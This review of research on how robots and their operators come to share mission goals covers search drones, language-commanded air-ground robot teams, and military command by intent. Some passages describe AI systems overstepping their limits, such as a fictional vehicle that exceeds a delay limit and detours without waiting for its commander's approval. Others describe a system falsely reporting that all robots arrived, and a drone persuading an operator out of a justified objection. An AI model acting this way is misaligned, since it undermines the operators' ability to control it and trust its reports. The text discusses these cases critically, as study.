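| Heat map | 297 s | 10.4 s | 2.16 |
| Both | 237 s | 8.7 s | 2.52 |

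The arrows were quick to follow but frustrating when they changed direction, because people couldn't see why. The heat map showed the reason but took more thought to read. With only the arrows, people who followed them more closely finished in fewer moves. With both displays, that relation was not significant, which suggests that people who could see the drone's estimates had better reasons for ignoring its advice.

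Everyone used the combined display last, so practice may explain some of its advantage in speed. The order of the other two displays was random, so the finding that people moved faster with arrows than with the heat map is more reliable. The person and the drone also had the same goal, which was to find the mines. The heat map showed the drone's estimate of where the mines were, whereas RINAO's reward map shows the software's estimate of what the operator values. An operator who disagreed with a drone's priorities would need to see a map like RINAO's.

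### A written goal can outlast its purpose

Agreement can also fade when no one does anything surprising. Lindley and colleagues describe work with software agents as a cycle in which people build enough shared understanding to act, act on it, gradually lose it as the situation changes, and have to rebuild it.

They base this on three cases from 2026. In a machine-learning research team, seven people described pursuing what everyone thought was the same objective, but with subtly different ideas of the priorities and of what would count as success. They often didn't discover these differences until the next meeting. In a small scientific team, a software agent asked structured questions one at a time, and three people gave three different answers to a single question. The third case was the researchers' own shared store of goals, plans and meeting records. Their agents consulted the written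 goals first, but the thinking behind those goals had since changed in meetings. The store also held transcripts of all 186 meetings, which was so much material that it was hard to tell what an agent was relying on.

The evidence is qualitative and comes from office and scientific work, and nobody has yet tested the framework on new cases. A search lasts hours instead of months, but its circumstances change faster. Suppose the operator sends the drone to the southern valley because another team is covering the northern one. If that team leaves for another emergency, the drone's instruction still matches what the operator said but may no longer match what they want. The drone flies south, just as the operator predicted, so Moorman and colleagues' scheme would detect no surprise. The operator would have to remember to update the drone, or the drone would have to record why it was sent south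 and check with the operator if that reason no longer held.

### When to interrupt a busy operator

Every check takes attention from someone who may be coordinating three teams by radio. A simple rule is to ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

where p is the probability that the robot's best guess is right, L is the cost of a wrong guess, and c is the cost of interrupting. Suppose a wrong guess would waste 10 minutes of flying, and an interruption costs the operator the equivalent of 1 minute. A drone that is 80 per cent sure should ask, because the expected loss from guessing is 2 minutes. At 95 per cent, the expected loss is half a minute, so it should carry on. If the operator is in the middle of directing a helicopter and the interruption would cost 4 minutes, even the drone that is 80 per cent sure should wait.

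Knowing p is the hard part. A drone that has misunderstood the mission may be confident in the wrong answer, and under the rule it would then stay silent when a question would be most useful. This is a good reason to ask before irreversible actions even when p seems high. Lindley and colleagues similarly recommend checking at "consequential moments", when someone is about to act on a possibly outdated goal or plan and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others.

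Luebbers uses a related rule to decide when a drone should explain its advice. The drone estimates what the person expects, based on the last advice it gave, and speaks up if the new advice differs by enough to justify the interruption. The difference can be in the expected reward or in the route. For the route, the drone adds up

T = Σ δ^distance

over the squares that are on only one of the two routes, where δ is a number below 1 and distance is how far each square is from the person. If δ is 0.8 and the routes differ at squares 1, 2 and 3 steps away, T is about 1.95. If they differ at squares 8, 9 and 10 steps away, T is about 0.41. If the explanation costs 1 on the same scale, the drone should explain the nearby change and leave the distant one until later.

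Ten graduate students in robotics and related fields watched recordings of a 21-turn treasure hunt and rated how useful an explanation would be each time the drones could offer one. The average rating was 2.34 out of 5 when the drones explained every turn, 2.74 when they explained every fourth turn, and 4.16 when they used the rule. The rule and the four-turn schedule each produced five explanations, so the rule did better because of its timing. But the students had nothing else to do, so the study couldn't measure how disruptive an explanation would be to somebody busy.

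The content of a drone's explanation also affects how people respond. In an online version of the game with 91 players, some explanations gave the expected result, such as how many moves it would take to reach a treasure by the new path and by the old one. Others showed how the chances of finding treasure had changed. Players who got expected results followed 83 per cent of the drones' advice and found 8.9 treasures on average, compared with 73 per cent and 7.4 for those who saw the chances. Players without explanations followed 71 per cent and found 6.3. Yet players who saw the chances rated the system as more trustworthy than those who got expected results did, and took longer over each move.

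In this game, persuading people helped because the drones usually gave good advice. A drone with the wrong priorities could use the same kind of sentence to talk its operator out of a justified objection. When the goal may be in doubt, the slower explanation is probably safer because it gives the operator something to disagree with.

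## Giving field robots their missions in ordinary language

Large language models let an operator give a robot a mission in one ordinary sentence, and robots have carried out such missions outdoors over distances of up to 1.2 kilometres. Getting the operator and robot to agree on the goal is harder than stating it, because the sentence leaves out much of what the operator wants, and most tests check only whether the robot followed the sentence as worded.

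### One sentence for a drone and a ground robot

*Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (Cladera, Ravichandran et al., 2025) describes a robot team built at the University of Pennsylvania. The operator gives a sentence to a ground robot, whose planner, SPINE, passes it to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The LLM lists the kinds of object that matter to the mission, and the robot sends this list to a drone overhead. The drone looks for those objects and builds a map of labelled points joined by lines. Each point is either an object or a place where the ground robot can drive. A line between two places marks a clear path, and a line between a place and an object means the robot can see the object from there. The map is plain text, so the LLM can read it and the robots can exchange it over a weak radio link.

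One mission began with a report that a bridge was blocked and a request to check. For this test, the ground robot worked alone with a map from satellite images. The mission went as follows:

1. The LLM listed what to look for: bridge, car, truck, bicycle, pedestrian, construction cone, debris and barrier.
2. It wrote a two-step plan, to drive to a certain point on the road and then map the bridge, and gave a reason for it. A separate program checked that the robot had these commands and that the map contained a path.
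3. At the bridge, the robot found a person, a car and a construction barrier. A model that describes images supplied more detail.
4. The LLM compared these findings with the request and reported that the bridge was probably blocked, perhaps temporarily.

The LLM receives every change to the map and can revise its plan each time. If the robot can't get through a supposedly clear path, the planner deletes that path and looks for another.

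The list in step 1 is useful because it shows the operator what the robot will treat as relevant. For example, it omits flood water and missing sections of deck, although the image descriptions might still have mentioned them. But neither the list nor the sentence gives the reason for the question. A cone and a pedestrian might stop an ambulance but not a rescue team on foot, and a human teammate would probably know who was waiting to cross.

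### Seven missions and their failures

| Operator's request | Successful runs | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Check reported activity near the red houses | 1 of 3 | 1,200 m |
| Inspect the black vehicle at the end of the driveway | 2 of 2 | 231 m |
| Check whether the bridge is blocked | 4 of 4 | 265 m |
| Say whether there is activity near the gate | 1 of 1 | 132 m |
| Find the parking lot 30 metres east of the bridge | 1 of 1 | 450 m |
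| Check reported construction around the eastern roads | Demonstration | About 760 m |
| Work with the drone to search for people | Demonstration | 695 m |

The ground robot did the first five missions alone, and the full team did the two demonstrations. In the search for people, the ground robot correctly identified five, missed one who was in view, and reported one who wasn't there.

In one of the two failed runs at the red houses, a gust of leaves disrupted the laser sensor and the robot lost track of its position. In the other, the robot lost communications. Neither failure was caused by misunderstood language. During the demonstrations, a safety operator also had to take over at times because the robot couldn't detect kerbs, puddles or potholes. GPT-4o is far behind the best models of late 2026, but a better LLM wouldn't have fixed any of these problems.

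Understanding the request was also of little use without a map. In a separate comparison, Cladera and colleagues told the ground robot to triage a chemical spill about 100 metres away and left it to work out that it should look for barrels and people. It succeeded in all three runs with a full map, five of six with the drone's map, and none of three without a map. *HEROIC* (2026), which simulates a drone and a ground robot that coordinate in natural language, reports a similar limit. In its lost-hiker scenario, where the drone had no clues, a systematic sweep on the ground did just as well.

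In one mission, the order placed a black vehicle at the end of the driveway when it was at the beginning. The robot went to the end, found nothing, doubled back and checked the colour of the vehicles it had passed. Most operators would want this, and it corrected the mistake without interrupting anyone. But the robot was guessing that the description was right and the location wrong. An operator who needed to know whether a particular car had left would have wanted to hear at once that the end of the driveway was empty. The planner has a command for asking the operator to clarify, but did not use it here.

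On the way to the red houses, the robot saw cars and people. It recorded them on its map but treated them as irrelevant because they weren't near the houses. This is a correct reading of the instruction, but an operator worried about intruders might have cared a lot about people on the road leading away from the houses.

### When communication dropped

Cladera and colleagues planned for the possibility that the robots would lose contact with each other. The drone periodically pauses mapping, flies to the ground robot's last known position, and delivers the map once it is within range, so a lost link causes a delay.

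Losing the link to GPT-4o was more serious, because the LLM ran on remote servers and was the only software that could interpret the operator's sentence. When the link failed during one of the red-house missions, the robot still had the sentence but could no longer plan.

The same laboratory has since used language models that run on the robot itself to interpret requests. Ravichandran, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to copy GPT-4o's plans for 3,200 invented situations. With SPINE, the small model succeeded in 92 per cent of tests, compared with 98 per cent for GPT-4o and 14 per cent for the small model before training. It did worst on vague requests, such as "find me a place to work", in places it had to explore, where it succeeded 75 per cent of the time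 and GPT-4o 83 per cent. There were only 45 tasks, so these figures are rough. Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field*, report the first drone planner that follows language using an onboard model. Running the model on board largely solves the problem of the lost link. However, the small model learned from GPT-4o's interpretations and not from any operator's, so it will tend to misread an operator in the same ways as GPT-4o.

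### Leaving a blank for what the operator didn't say

*OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026) handles incomplete commands more carefully. An operator directs a simulated spacecraft that inspects another in orbit. An LLM converts each command into a form, filling in only what the command supports. The form has fields for the manoeuvres, their durations, the positions to reach, the total time, any hard limits and the order of priorities.

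In one example, the operator wants the spacecraft to drift towards the target, spend one orbit near it and withdraw to a point ahead of it. The operation must take at most five orbits, and saving fuel matters more than observation quality.

| Field | From the command | After planning |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of the approach | Blank | 2.5 orbits |
| Time near the target | 1 orbit | 1 orbit |
| Duration of the withdrawal | Blank | 1.5 orbits |
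| Total time | At most 5 orbits | 5 orbits |
| Priorities | Fuel before observation | Fuel before observation |

A blank is safer than a guess because later stages of the software can fill a blank but can't change a field that already has a value. Suppose the LLM had entered 3 orbits for the approach, which is within the permitted range of 2 to 4. The withdrawal takes at least 1.5 orbits, so the total would be at least 5.5, and the planner would be unable to carry out a feasible command. A guess that happened to fit could do more harm, because nobody could tell it from something the operator had ordered. With a blank, the planner can choose the duration that best serves the stated priorities, and a reviewer can see which decisions were the operator's.

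The protection is weakest for the priorities and hard limits, the part of the form closest to the mission goal. If the operator doesn't specify them, the software inserts default values instead of leaving blanks. An operator who cared most about observation but didn't mention it would get the default order of priorities. The planner also fills the remaining blanks without prompting the operator.

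Takubo and colleagues tested the LLMs on three sets of 100 commands. They used one set to develop the instructions to the LLM and held back the other two. Both held-back sets described new missions, one in familiar styles of wording and the other in a new, clipped radio style. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra filled in the entire form correctly for 98 per cent of the commands in every set. Two much smaller models did so for 70 to 78 per cent of the commands in the held-back sets.

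The form helped a great deal. When GPT-5.6 Terra had to propose durations and positions without the form or the list of possible manoeuvres, it rarely produced a flight that matched the command. Automatic checking also raised one small model's score on the development set from 75 to 88 per cent. A program flagged inconsistencies, and the model had up to two more attempts to fix them. Further attempts brought no improvement, because most of the remaining errors were valid forms with the wrong meaning, which the program couldn't detect.

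### A goal the operator can check

In the Brown University doctoral thesis *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey (2026) treats the robot's understanding of what a person meant as something to examine before the robot acts. Quartey calls this the intent interface and separates it from the questions of whether the robot's actions worked and whether its map is still accurate.

The thesis's system, LIMP, uses an LLM to translate an instruction into temporal logic, a notation for what must happen, in what order, and what must never happen. For an instruction to take a green toy to a whiteboard, the formula is in essence

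F(near toy ∧ F(holding toy ∧ F(near whiteboard ∧ F(toy released at whiteboard))))

where F means "eventually" and ∧ means "and". Other software finds the toy and the whiteboard in the robot's earlier pictures. The planner then turns the formula into a series of stages and looks for a route through all of them. If the instruction rules out going near something, the planner treats the area around it as an obstacle.

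Before the robot moves, LIMP shows the operator a list of the objects and stages in English, with the question "Does this match your intention?" Fixed rules generate this list from the formula, so any mistranslation appears in it, whereas a fluent summary by an LLM might obscure the error. If the operator objects, the LLM translates the instruction again.

The read-back can still repeat an ambiguity. LIMP defines "in front of" and "left of" relative to the origin of its map, regardless of where the operator stands. An operator facing the other way could approve "the whiteboard in front of the toy" while thinking of a different whiteboard. LIMP also displays the chosen objects in three dimensions, so an operator who looked at the display would see the mistake.

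Quartey tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments. For the 39 that combined descriptions of places with rules about order or avoidance, its plans met every requirement 79 per cent of the time. Two other planners, one that chose a sequence of skills and one that wrote code, each scored 38 per cent. All three used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the scores are out of date, but the gap shows the value of writing the requirements down formally. These results came before any correction by a user.

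### A correct translation is not a shared goal

OrbitTAMP's 98 per cent measures how accurately the LLM translates commands. Takubo and colleagues wrote the answers first. They filled in a form, used templates to turn it into a command, and scored the LLM on how well it recovered the form. This is a good way to test translation, because there is exactly one right answer. But it doesn't show how often the software would identify what an operator wants, because the test had no operator with unspoken priorities. A duration left blank in the answer, for example, meant that no particular duration was wanted.

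Even a correctly translated command can fail at a later step. Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, trace commands through a simulated fleet of twenty robots. They check separately whether a plan has a valid format, matches the meaning of the command, gives the robots a feasible route and reaches the required positions. In one session, the operator asked for a column, but the software accepted a plan that put the robots side by side. In another, a revised plan dropped one of the requested robots from the list used to check arrivals, so the system reported "All agents arrived" although that robot had never moved. Their completion measure did not cover the operator's intent.

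A robot can also treat a command as complete too soon. *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026) found that an LLM directing a robot team stopped actively monitoring after covering the search area once. In a disaster, hazards spread and people move, so the operator probably wants the team to keep looking. The paper's remedy includes telling the LLM how old each observation is and prompting it again in response to tasks and events.

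Tests with real operators could show whether a robot understands the goal behind an instruction. Researchers could give operators different reasons for the same mission and let them instruct the robot however they liked. One might need to get an ambulance across a bridge, and another might be worried about someone standing on it. Both might say "Check the bridge", and a robot that sent them identical reports would have understood the sentence but not the goals. As with RINAO, researchers could compare the robot with people doing the same task. The tests would also show whether operators notice errors when they read the robot's interpretation of their instructions, which matters more than whether the software can display that interpretation.

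The user studies from 2026 don't test whether a robot has correctly interpreted a goal that the person chose. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people typed corrections to a robot in their own words, which is more realistic than using templates. But the researchers showed them the movement the robot was supposed to make, so the goal was assigned and fully visible. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) had people monitor a simulated drone mission with and without AI guidance, and asked about mental demand, effort and frustration. It didn't measure whether the system had correctly identified the operator's priorities.

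### Free language, structured phrases and sketches

An operator could also build phrases from menus, as in RINAO, or draw on a map. Each method has different strengths.

| | Free language | Structured phrases | Sketches and points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Quick to begin, but may need many follow-ups | Slower until the operator knows the menus | Quick for places, poor for order and reasons |
| Ambiguity | High, and sometimes hidden | Low for anything the menus cover | Low about where, high about why |
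| Checking | The operator has to check a translation | The operator can read the instruction directly | The operator can see the place on the map |

The entries for speed are the least certain. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), which turns one instruction into a mission for several drones, leaves for future work a comparison with manual waypoint planning that will measure planning time, workload and how well people detect errors. In the Pennsylvania demonstrations, a one-sentence mission turned into a conversation. The operator intervened 21 times in 35 minutes during the construction mission and 19 times in 40 minutes during the search for people. The time taken to say the first sentence is therefore a poor measure of the operator's effort, though many of the later messages were responses to what the robot had found and don't necessarily mean that the first sentence failed.

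The evidence on ambiguity is better. Takubo and colleagues also tried a parser with fixed rules and no LLM. It filled in 92 per cent of the forms correctly when the wording was familiar, but only 57 per cent in the radio style. GPT-5.6 Terra still reached 98 per cent in that style. Fixed rules are therefore a reasonable choice for a trained crew with an agreed vocabulary, but not for a volunteer who has just joined the search. With the rules, 85 per cent of the radio-style commands led to a completed flight plan, but only 60 per cent led to one that met the command. The completed plans that did not meet the command would have looked like successes to anyone who checked only that the spacecraft had a valid route.

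LIMP's translation into logic preserved stated requirements well but was less good at supplying implied ones. It succeeded with all 25 instructions in simple, structured wording. Some of another 25 only hinted at what the speaker wanted. In one, a speaker who liked fruit wanted something they would enjoy put on the yellow sofa. LIMP succeeded with 76 per cent of this second set, while the planner that chose a sequence of skills succeeded with 96 per cent.

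The methods can also be combined. The system in *Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models* (2025) first rewrites users' descriptions to fit an expert's template. It completed 100 per cent of basic missions, 93 per cent of those that needed more complex code and 87 per cent of advanced ones. The operator of a search drone could describe a mission in their own words. The drone could then put the description into a form like OrbitTAMP's, show the places on a map and read the rest back using fixed rules. After that, it could ask about any blank that would change where it flew. A rule would trigger this question more dependably than an LLM, since LLMs often fail to ask.

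For the order "Search the valley", the form might have the place filled in but leave blank what to do in fog and who is waiting for the result. Those blanks would prompt the questions that the drone in the foggy valley needed to ask before launch. But they would appear only if a designer had thought to include those fields.

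## The proposal to command military robots by stating intent

Armies state the purpose of an order so that subordinates know what to do in situations the order doesn't cover. Hepworth and colleagues, four researchers based in Australia, want commanders to do the same with robots. Their model, meaningful human command, is the fullest proposal for directing robots as armies direct human subordinates. They argue for it and illustrate it with a fictional mission, using a vehicle that doesn't exist, but they have not run a trial.

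### From control to command

The proposal responds to an older idea, meaningful human control, which came from worries about weapons that could roam a wide area for long periods without a supervisor. It has no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues take four common elements from earlier reviews. Operators need enough training to make informed decisions about the system. They also need the means and time to intervene. The system must be predictable and reliable, and somebody must be accountable for it from design to disposal.

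Under meaningful human command, the commander delegates instead of supervising. The commander tells the robot what to achieve, why, and within what limits, and the robot decides how. The term comes from a 2023 paper by S. K. Devitt, who based the idea on the medical practice of letting patients record in advance which treatments they would accept if they became unable to speak. A commander would record which actions a weapon may take in a range of situations. Hepworth and colleagues rely less on listing situations and more on stating a purpose.

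Supporters of the proposal argue that an enemy will try to jam the radio link needed for continuous supervision, and that a robot that waits for a person loses the speed that made it worth using. These are good reasons to prepare a robot for moments when it can't ask, but weaker reasons to give up on control. Hepworth and colleagues see an inherent conflict between control and autonomy, yet they accept that control needn't mean steering the robot, and their model still includes training, testing and regular reports. The practical difference is what a robot may do when it reaches a limit and no person answers.

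### Which principles of mission command a robot could meet

Mission command is the current name for delegating through intent. In a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army, R. J. Bunker rated how far its principles apply to machines. Hepworth and colleagues reassessed six of the principles and changed four of the ratings.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | Their reason |
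|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | The commander can have confidence in the robot, but the robot can't trust the commander |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes | The robot can hold a working model of the mission and its limits |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Intent gives the robot's planner its objectives and constraints |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Orders state a result and leave the method open |
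| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds | The robot can solve local problems that nobody programmed it for |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | The robot can estimate risks and compare them |

They attribute the changes to recent advances in AI, their review of the research, and the fictional mission. The fictional mission is not evidence, since the vehicle understands its orders only because the researchers wrote it that way. They also acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only in the humans, and that nobody has properly defined a machine's understanding, let alone measured it. This makes a plain "yes" hard to justify. Bunker's "yes and no" is closer to the evidence from robots that take missions in ordinary language. These robots can follow a sentence outdoors, but researchers have rarely tested whether they understood its purpose.

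The rating for risk combines the ability to estimate a risk with the ability to judge whether the mission is worth it. Software can estimate the chance that an enemy will spot a vehicle. In the story, the commander decides whether to accept that chance, at least until the radio fails.

### A wounded soldier, a blocked track and a lost message

In the story, a soldier needs immediate surgery, but nearby anti-aircraft weapons rule out evacuation by air. The commander tells an autonomous ground vehicle aloud that the soldier must reach surgical care, and states the evacuation's priorities and limits. The vehicle offers three routes.

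| Route | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Over open ground | Fastest | The enemy is most likely to see it, and may fire on the rest of the unit |
| Off-road, partly under trees | Moderate risk of detection | Debris often blocks the way |
| Steep and well hidden | Lowest risk of detection | Slow, and could exhaust the vehicle's energy |

The vehicle also estimates journey time, energy use and the chance of a breakdown. The commander tries out changes, such as a different speed, and chooses the route under the trees. The final order puts concealment before speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure rises above normal limits. If leaving the route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle reads back the mission, the route and the main constraints, and sets off.

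Hepworth and colleagues turn this exchange into a general requirement, with one change to the order. The commander should learn the robot's performance limits before stating the intent. The robot should acknowledge the intent and present its plan and counterplans. Starting with the limits makes sense because operators who misjudge a robot's abilities tend to leave out part of what they want.

On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, and the commander agrees. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and a detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it has not got through, and takes the detour without waiting. The commander receives the news partway through the detour and approves, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

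Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, in which the vehicle exceeds a limit to serve the larger purpose. But the order required the vehicle to notify the commander without specifying whether to wait for an answer, or what to do if the message failed. A reader could conclude that the vehicle exceeded its authority, as Hepworth and colleagues do, or that it did all it could to comply. The order also doesn't make clear whether the 5 per cent limit applies to each delay or to the total. If the detour's delay is in addition to the time lost to dust, the total is nearer 10 per cent. If the limit applied to each delay separately, several small ones could add up without a report.

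The intent was to save the soldier's life, stay under cover and avoid delay. The fallen tree forced a choice between the last two, which the commander had already ranked. If the soldier had started bleeding again, the open ground might have been the better choice, but the order doesn't specify when the soldier's condition should outweigh concealment. This problem doesn't arise in the story because the soldier stays stable. The vehicle also chooses what its commander wanted, which army officers facing surprises did only about a third to a half of the time.

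### What US policy requires of weapons

US policy has a different default for weapons that can't stay within their limits. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, covers both autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, and semi-autonomous ones. Testing and training must give sufficient confidence that these weapons will complete an attack within a time frame, an area and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do so must break off the attack or get more input from its operator before continuing.

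The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't apply to the casualty vehicle unless the vehicle carried weapons. But a weapon that passed such a limit during an attack, got no answer and carried on would break the rule. Either default can be right, because a patient may die if an ambulance stops, while a target can usually be attacked later if an attacking drone stops. Hepworth and colleagues offer their model for all military AI, including weapons, so it needs a way to set the default for each task.

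The directive's word "intentions" also requires much less than a commander's intent. A weapon could stay within its time and area limits by obeying a clock and a virtual fence, without storing any reason for the attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case where the reason would matter. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one. A human subordinate would consider what the attack was for. If it was meant to stop the tanks from advancing together, it may already have succeeded. Even a drone that stored this purpose would have to recognise the same tanks among any others nearby, so asking or breaking off would still be safer.

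Command by intent is also somewhat at odds with the way the Pentagon approves weapons. With a few exceptions, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development and again before its use in the field. They must review it again if its missions or surroundings change substantially from those they approved. A robot commanded by intent is attractive because it can handle situations that nobody planned for, but testing is least likely to have covered those situations.

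The rule's wording dates from January 2023 and may have changed since. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, but it isn't clear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

Also in June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also require human supervision, a means of stopping the system, and records of how it selected targets. The draft would therefore require both command and control. However, officials said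 in an October report by a congressional watchdog that the Pentagon's AI projects don't always closely follow its own guidelines, according to Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### Whether a robot can be a teammate

Treating a robot as a teammate is attractive because soldiers already know how to brief teammates. They can explain a purpose, ask "What will you do if the track is blocked?" and listen for a bad answer without learning a new notation. The purpose also remains useful after the route fails. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed the robots than in teams where machines gave the directions. That is evidence that soldiers want to be in charge, but it doesn't show that they want robots as teammates rather than tools.

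*Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, a 2019 US Army Research Laboratory report by Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, argues that human teams are only a metaphor for teams of people and software agents. Agents lack a theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows, wants and is likely to do, so they have trouble anticipating what their teammates will need. The report gives the example of telling a robot to put down a glass of water. A person would look for a table rather than drop the glass or leave it on the floor. A commander's statement of intent can be short only because its readers use this kind of common sense to fill in the rest. A robot that can't do this needs a longer statement or has to ask more questions, and either takes up time the commander hoped to save.

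The report dates from 2019 and gives Siri and Alexa as examples of popular speech systems. A current LLM would probably know what to do with the glass. But it is harder to know what a particular commander wants today than what people generally want, and small LLMs still miss many unstated goals in tests. Barnes and colleagues accept briefing a robot in human terms. They think people and agents need to communicate much as people do with each other, even though agents process information differently, and they want the person to be the senior partner.

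In the proposal's example, software has sent a ground robot to watch a bridge, but the robot falls behind schedule just as the task becomes more urgent. The operator can give timeliness more weight and let the software replan, or suggest sending a drone and have the software work out the consequences. Rescuers revise a search drone's priorities on a map in a similar way. The operator can correct the goal directly, so the software doesn't have to infer that it has changed.

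Ben Shneiderman, who would call the vehicle a supertool, argues that designers can combine a high level of automation with a high level of human control. Much of the casualty story fits this description. The commander compares routes, adjusts settings and decides what the vehicle must report, while the vehicle does all the driving. The commander can do this without thinking of the vehicle as a colleague.

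Hepworth and colleagues can answer that even excellent controls are useless when no signal gets through. A defender of Shneiderman's view could reply that the commander can exercise control beforehand, by choosing what the vehicle should do if it loses contact. In the story, the vehicle had warned that debris often blocked the route under the trees, so a standing instruction would have handled the fallen tree as well as a statement of intent. Stating intent has a clear advantage only when the link is down and something happens that nobody foresaw.

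### When a robot sounds like a colleague

People may credit a robot with understanding it lacks if it briefs its commander fluently. Hepworth and colleagues raise this worry themselves, with the example of a supply vehicle that follows the platoon sergeant everywhere unless told not to. It does so because a quirk in its reward function gives extra weight to familiar data when it chooses which beacon to follow, but soldiers might decide it has bonded with the sergeant, like a military dog. The mistake is harmless until someone relies on the supposed loyalty, for example by assuming the vehicle would stay with the sergeant if he were wounded and his beacon stopped working.

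Hepworth and colleagues also suggest giving robots the equivalent of a rank, to show which missions they are suited to and how information should flow. They say this isn't meant to humanise the robots. But soldiers learn throughout their careers that rank reflects experience and judgement, so a certificate listing approved missions would carry the same information with less risk of confusion.

The best reply is that designers can make a robot show its limits, no matter how it sounds. Barnes and colleagues describe experiments on three military tasks in which software displayed its plan, its reasoning, and its predicted outcomes and their likelihood. Operators became better at telling when to use the software's suggestions and when to reject them. Their trust stayed the same or rose, even though the displays revealed where the software's information didn't match the real world. But each trial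 was a single decision about a static situation, unconnected to the previous trial. The experiments don't show whether operators would keep questioning a robot after it had been right for hours.

### Who answers for the detour

If the soldier had died on the detour, a human driver would have had to justify the decision and could have been disciplined if it was reckless. The vehicle could provide a log of what it did, but punishing it would be meaningless. Mission command among people makes both the superior and the subordinate answerable, and replacing the subordinate with a robot leaves only the superior.

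Hepworth and colleagues reply that this leaves no gap in responsibility, because a chain of human decisions lies behind every robot that an army deploys. Commanders already answer for what they delegate, and military law and doctrine provide ways to hold them to account. This is a good answer to the fear that nobody would be responsible, but it is less helpful for deciding who is, because they place accountability at the level of the whole unit. The commander could then blame the people who certified the vehicle, and those people could blame the commander's order.

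Holding the commander responsible would be fair only if they had good reason to expect what the vehicle did. The vehicle's training and certification provide some of that reason. Its read-back covered the mission, the route and the main constraints, but the commander also needed to hear what it would do if a message did not get through.
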